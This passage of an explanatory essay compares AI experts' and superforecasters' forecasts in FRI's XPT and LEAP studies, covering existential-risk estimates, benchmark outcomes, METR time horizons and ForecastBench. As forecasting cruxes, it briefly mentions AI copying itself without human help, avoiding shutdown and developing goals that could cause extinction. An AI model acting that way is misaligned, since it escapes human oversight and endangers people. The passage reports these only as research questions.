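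If every expert answered consistently and thought faster progress riskier, each expert's overall probability must lie between their figures for slow and rapid progress, so the median overall probability must be between 2% and 10%. That range is below the XPT's 12%, but FRI chose the two sets of experts differently.

The fivefold difference in forecast risk between slow and rapid progress doesn't show how much safer people would be if AI progress slowed and nothing else changed. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments do little, and those conditions would themselves raise the risk.

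### Why agreement about progress can leave the risk gap open

In April and May 2023, FRI ran what it called an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom FRI found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Because FRI chose participants who disagreed, the gap between them can't be used to estimate the gap between experts and superforecasters in general. The project is more useful for showing what the disagreement was about.

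Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed. Their continued disagreement also weakens the idea that the XPT failed to bring forecasts closer only because its debates took place in comment threads among tired participants.

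In 2023, the two groups already agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and LEAP asked a similar question about AGI in Wave 8. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 88%, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

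The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards: how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. FRI asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

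The gap between the two groups nearly closed when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics expected any disaster to come much later than the concerned group did, but they were not confident that AI would turn out well.

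The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One reader of the study replied that the group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a case needs them. The second reader has a point about how much confidence such arguments deserve, but history is also a poor guide to a technology that has never existed before.

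FRI asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. FRI expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Small numbers might be expected here, because if people knew of one near-term question that would settle most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

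Most LEAP questions cover the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities, which were weak cruxes. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments for such dangers did not persuade the sceptics, but they said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress produced no such demonstration.

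## Which group the resolved questions favour

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had resolved, and FRI published the forecasters' scores that September. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. AI experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, though both groups underestimated progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

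### AI progress in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to four outcomes that later occurred. Three were the scores that AI models reached on MATH, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a reading-comprehension test with long passages). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

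| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

For Olympiad gold, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly. The experts came out ahead by 0.119, and their higher forecast carried little risk. If AI had missed gold, they would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.001.

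The ratios measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who failed to foresee it in 2022 would probably have been wrong four times. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker than the odds of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent. It may not be much stronger than the 2 or 4 to 1 that a single question provides.

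The expert figures may also come from very few people. FRI attributes them to "domain experts", the same label it uses for the 9% forecast of AGI by 2030, which was the median of five AI experts.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

When FRI scored superforecasters alongside experts answering questions in their own fields, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

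Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, but were more accurate only on AI. They may have understood AI better. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, which helped their accuracy on AI but not on hydrogen. Four closely related AI outcomes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

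Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The success of the simple rules is therefore weaker evidence about AI benchmarks, where scores were rising fast.

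FRI sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate group was neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test of the risk gap, because the accuracy scores combined AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices, which a participant could forecast well without understanding AI. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experts who were less wrong about AI benchmarks must also be less wrong about catastrophe. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI. FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different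 views on extinction.

### LEAP forecasts and what has happened since

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but neither the paper by Murphy and colleagues nor the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) summaries of Waves 4 and 8 compare the accuracy of experts and superforecasters. In the Wave 4 summary, FRI was still looking forward to learning which panelists were most accurate. The published medians allow a cruder comparison.

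| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Latest outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 1 January 2026 | 31% | Similar | 40.7% | Date passed |
| FrontierMath score by 1 January 2031 | 75% | Similar | 94% by September 2026 | Overtaken, not yet due |
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | Similar | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI, November 2026 | Depends on the Clay Institute |
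| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Due 31 December 2026 |
| METR 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Open |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | Likely parity, July 2026 | Disputed |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In mid-2025, when the best score was 19%, LEAP asked for the highest score any model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a result of 40.7% for the first date, a figure it used to resolve a different survey. The median expert had put the 75th percentile at 41.3%, so the result was high but not shocking.

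The later forecasts were much further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert's 75th percentile was 70% for the start of 2028 and 93% for the start of 2031. The typical expert therefore gave models less than a one-in-four chance of reaching 94% by the end of 2030, but they did so more than four years before then.

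Lower scores from later models can't change this, because the question is about the highest score reached. But FRI could still settle on a figure other than 94%. The question covers only the three easier tiers of problems, as they stood in April 2025, and FRI can adjust the result if it finds that models were trained on the problems. The correction would have to be very large to bring the score down to 75%.

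None of this separates the two groups, since Murphy and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts. (The public was further off, with a median of 50% for the start of 2031.)

Experts' forecasts were also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and FRI says the question will resolve at that figure or higher. One reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so the score is a noisy measure of ability. A quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, but that does not show how the typical superforecaster compared with the typical expert.

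### The Riemann hypothesis and the Clay Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert in August and September 2025 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with AI, appeared in November 2026.

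Besides the proof itself, LEAP requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and probably could not have been produced without AI. If the institute has made no such report by the relevant date, the question resolves "No".

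Many panelists with low forecasts had this kind of delay in mind. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and the only prize so far came more than seven years after publication. But LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution, not an award, so the institute could in principle satisfy it sooner.

The scores depend heavily on when the institute reports a solution. If it does so by the end of 2027, a 10% forecast for that date gets a Brier score of 0.81. If it reports later, the same forecast gets 0.01, so a panelist who was badly wrong about mathematics could still get an excellent score. Other low forecasters had doubted the technology itself. One domain expert wrote that the current generation of AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative work at all, and another cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said much the same in June 2025. The 2026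 proof counts against those arguments however the institute responds, but it favours neither group because their forecasts were similar.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a human expert three hours. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours.

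The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts' and superforecasters' medians for the end of 2026 differ by 0.1 hours, which is too little to favour either group. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, less than half an hour below both medians. More than seven months of the year remained, and both medians will prove too low if a later model improves on that result by half an hour before the year ends.

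The two groups differed more on when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. The Mythos result is about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Reaching eight hours by the end of 2028 would require one doubling about every 23 months, and reaching it by the end of 2030 would require one every 41 months. Both dates imply a marked slowdown, because the top score had just doubled in a single update. The horizon now looks likely to reach eight hours before 2029, which would be closer to the superforecasters' median than to the experts'.

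### AI against the superforecasters

ForecastBench is FRI's test of how well AI systems forecast. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and half come from data series such as share prices. In LEAP's Wave 5, published in February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date, and FRI called them the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting.

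Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to that word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites the panelists' written reasons. Several superforecasters expected an early AI win because of how the test works. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions reward quick access to data more than judgment. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Others thought the human score would be hard to beat, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

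The objection that ForecastBench favours machines is a good reason not to read the 2028 date as optimism about AI in general, but it does not make the date less accurate. Panelists were forecasting a result on that test, so someone who expected an early win because the test favours machines could be right for that reason. Forecasting is also the superforecasters' field, so they had the specialist knowledge on this question, and they expected faster progress than the AI experts did.

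The first claim that AI had matched superforecasters came before Wave 5, in November 2025, when *AIA Forecaster* reported that a system from the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled them on ForecastBench. But when Good Judgment published its objection, superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard, and the best AI system's error on the prediction-platform questions was almost 50% higher than theirs.

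In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-platform questions. The overall difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so FRI found no good evidence that either was better. As with LEAP's own comparisons, this does not show that they are equal. FRI said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

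Good Judgment replied that the comparison set AI systems that keep improving against human forecasts from two years earlier. It also raised the possibility that the AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each prediction-platform question, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), measures how much ForecastBench entries improved on the market price. Repeating the price would earn 70.93 points on ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than that, and Cassi scored 5.67 more. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly better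 than the price if tested alone.

This is compatible with FRI's claim, because two forecasters can match each other without either clearly beating the market. But it shows that the measured human advantage was small to begin with. That measurement rests on 57 resolved questions that 39 superforecasters answered on one day in July 2024, and they had also seen the market prices.

AI systems have also done well outside ForecastBench, which makes it less likely that their success depends on a quirk of that benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews analyses from the forecasting site Metaculus, put AI systems ahead of the public but behind the best forecasters. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. De Neufville (2026) cites these rankings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* to explain why he no longer believes, as he did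 a year earlier, that AI is far behind skilled people. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the rankings don't depend on his opinion. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

LEAP's question requires AI to win, not just reach parity, and the new superforecaster round could change the level AI has to beat. But AI was close enough by mid-2026 that the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 will probably turn out to be more accurate than the experts' forecast of 2030.

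### Scores from outside FRI

Todd reached a different ranking in October 2026, when he looked back over 18 months of AI forecasts. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He said he had underestimated it too, having expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. In one of his examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but he estimates the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

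Todd's ranking agrees with the results of the XPT's AI questions but not with LEAP's medians. In LEAP, the two groups did equally well on mathematics, and superforecasters look closer on METR's horizon and ForecastBench. Timing may be part of the reason, since these last two questions date from 2026, and Wave 8 suggests that superforecasters had by then raised their expectations of AI more than experts had. Todd's ranking is independent evidence only to the extent that he used forecasts from outside FRI's surveys.

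The survey that Epoch AI scored is a useful check on whether every group underestimated AI progress. Its 421 forecasters, mostly early-career readers of the AI Digest newsletter, expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Early in 2025 they forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of the year, which was almost exactly right and closer than the 31% that LEAP's experts forecast months later. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test, but the actual score was 82%. On a programming test they forecast 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. They expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

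Within this group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was not associated with a particular view of the long run.

A few of the survey's questions dealt with danger more directly than benchmarks do. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help people without expertise, and it cites another study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake. That is a reason for both groups to worry more about misuse, but a model that could help make a weapon falls far short of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and no resolved question has tested the forecasts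 of such a catastrophe.
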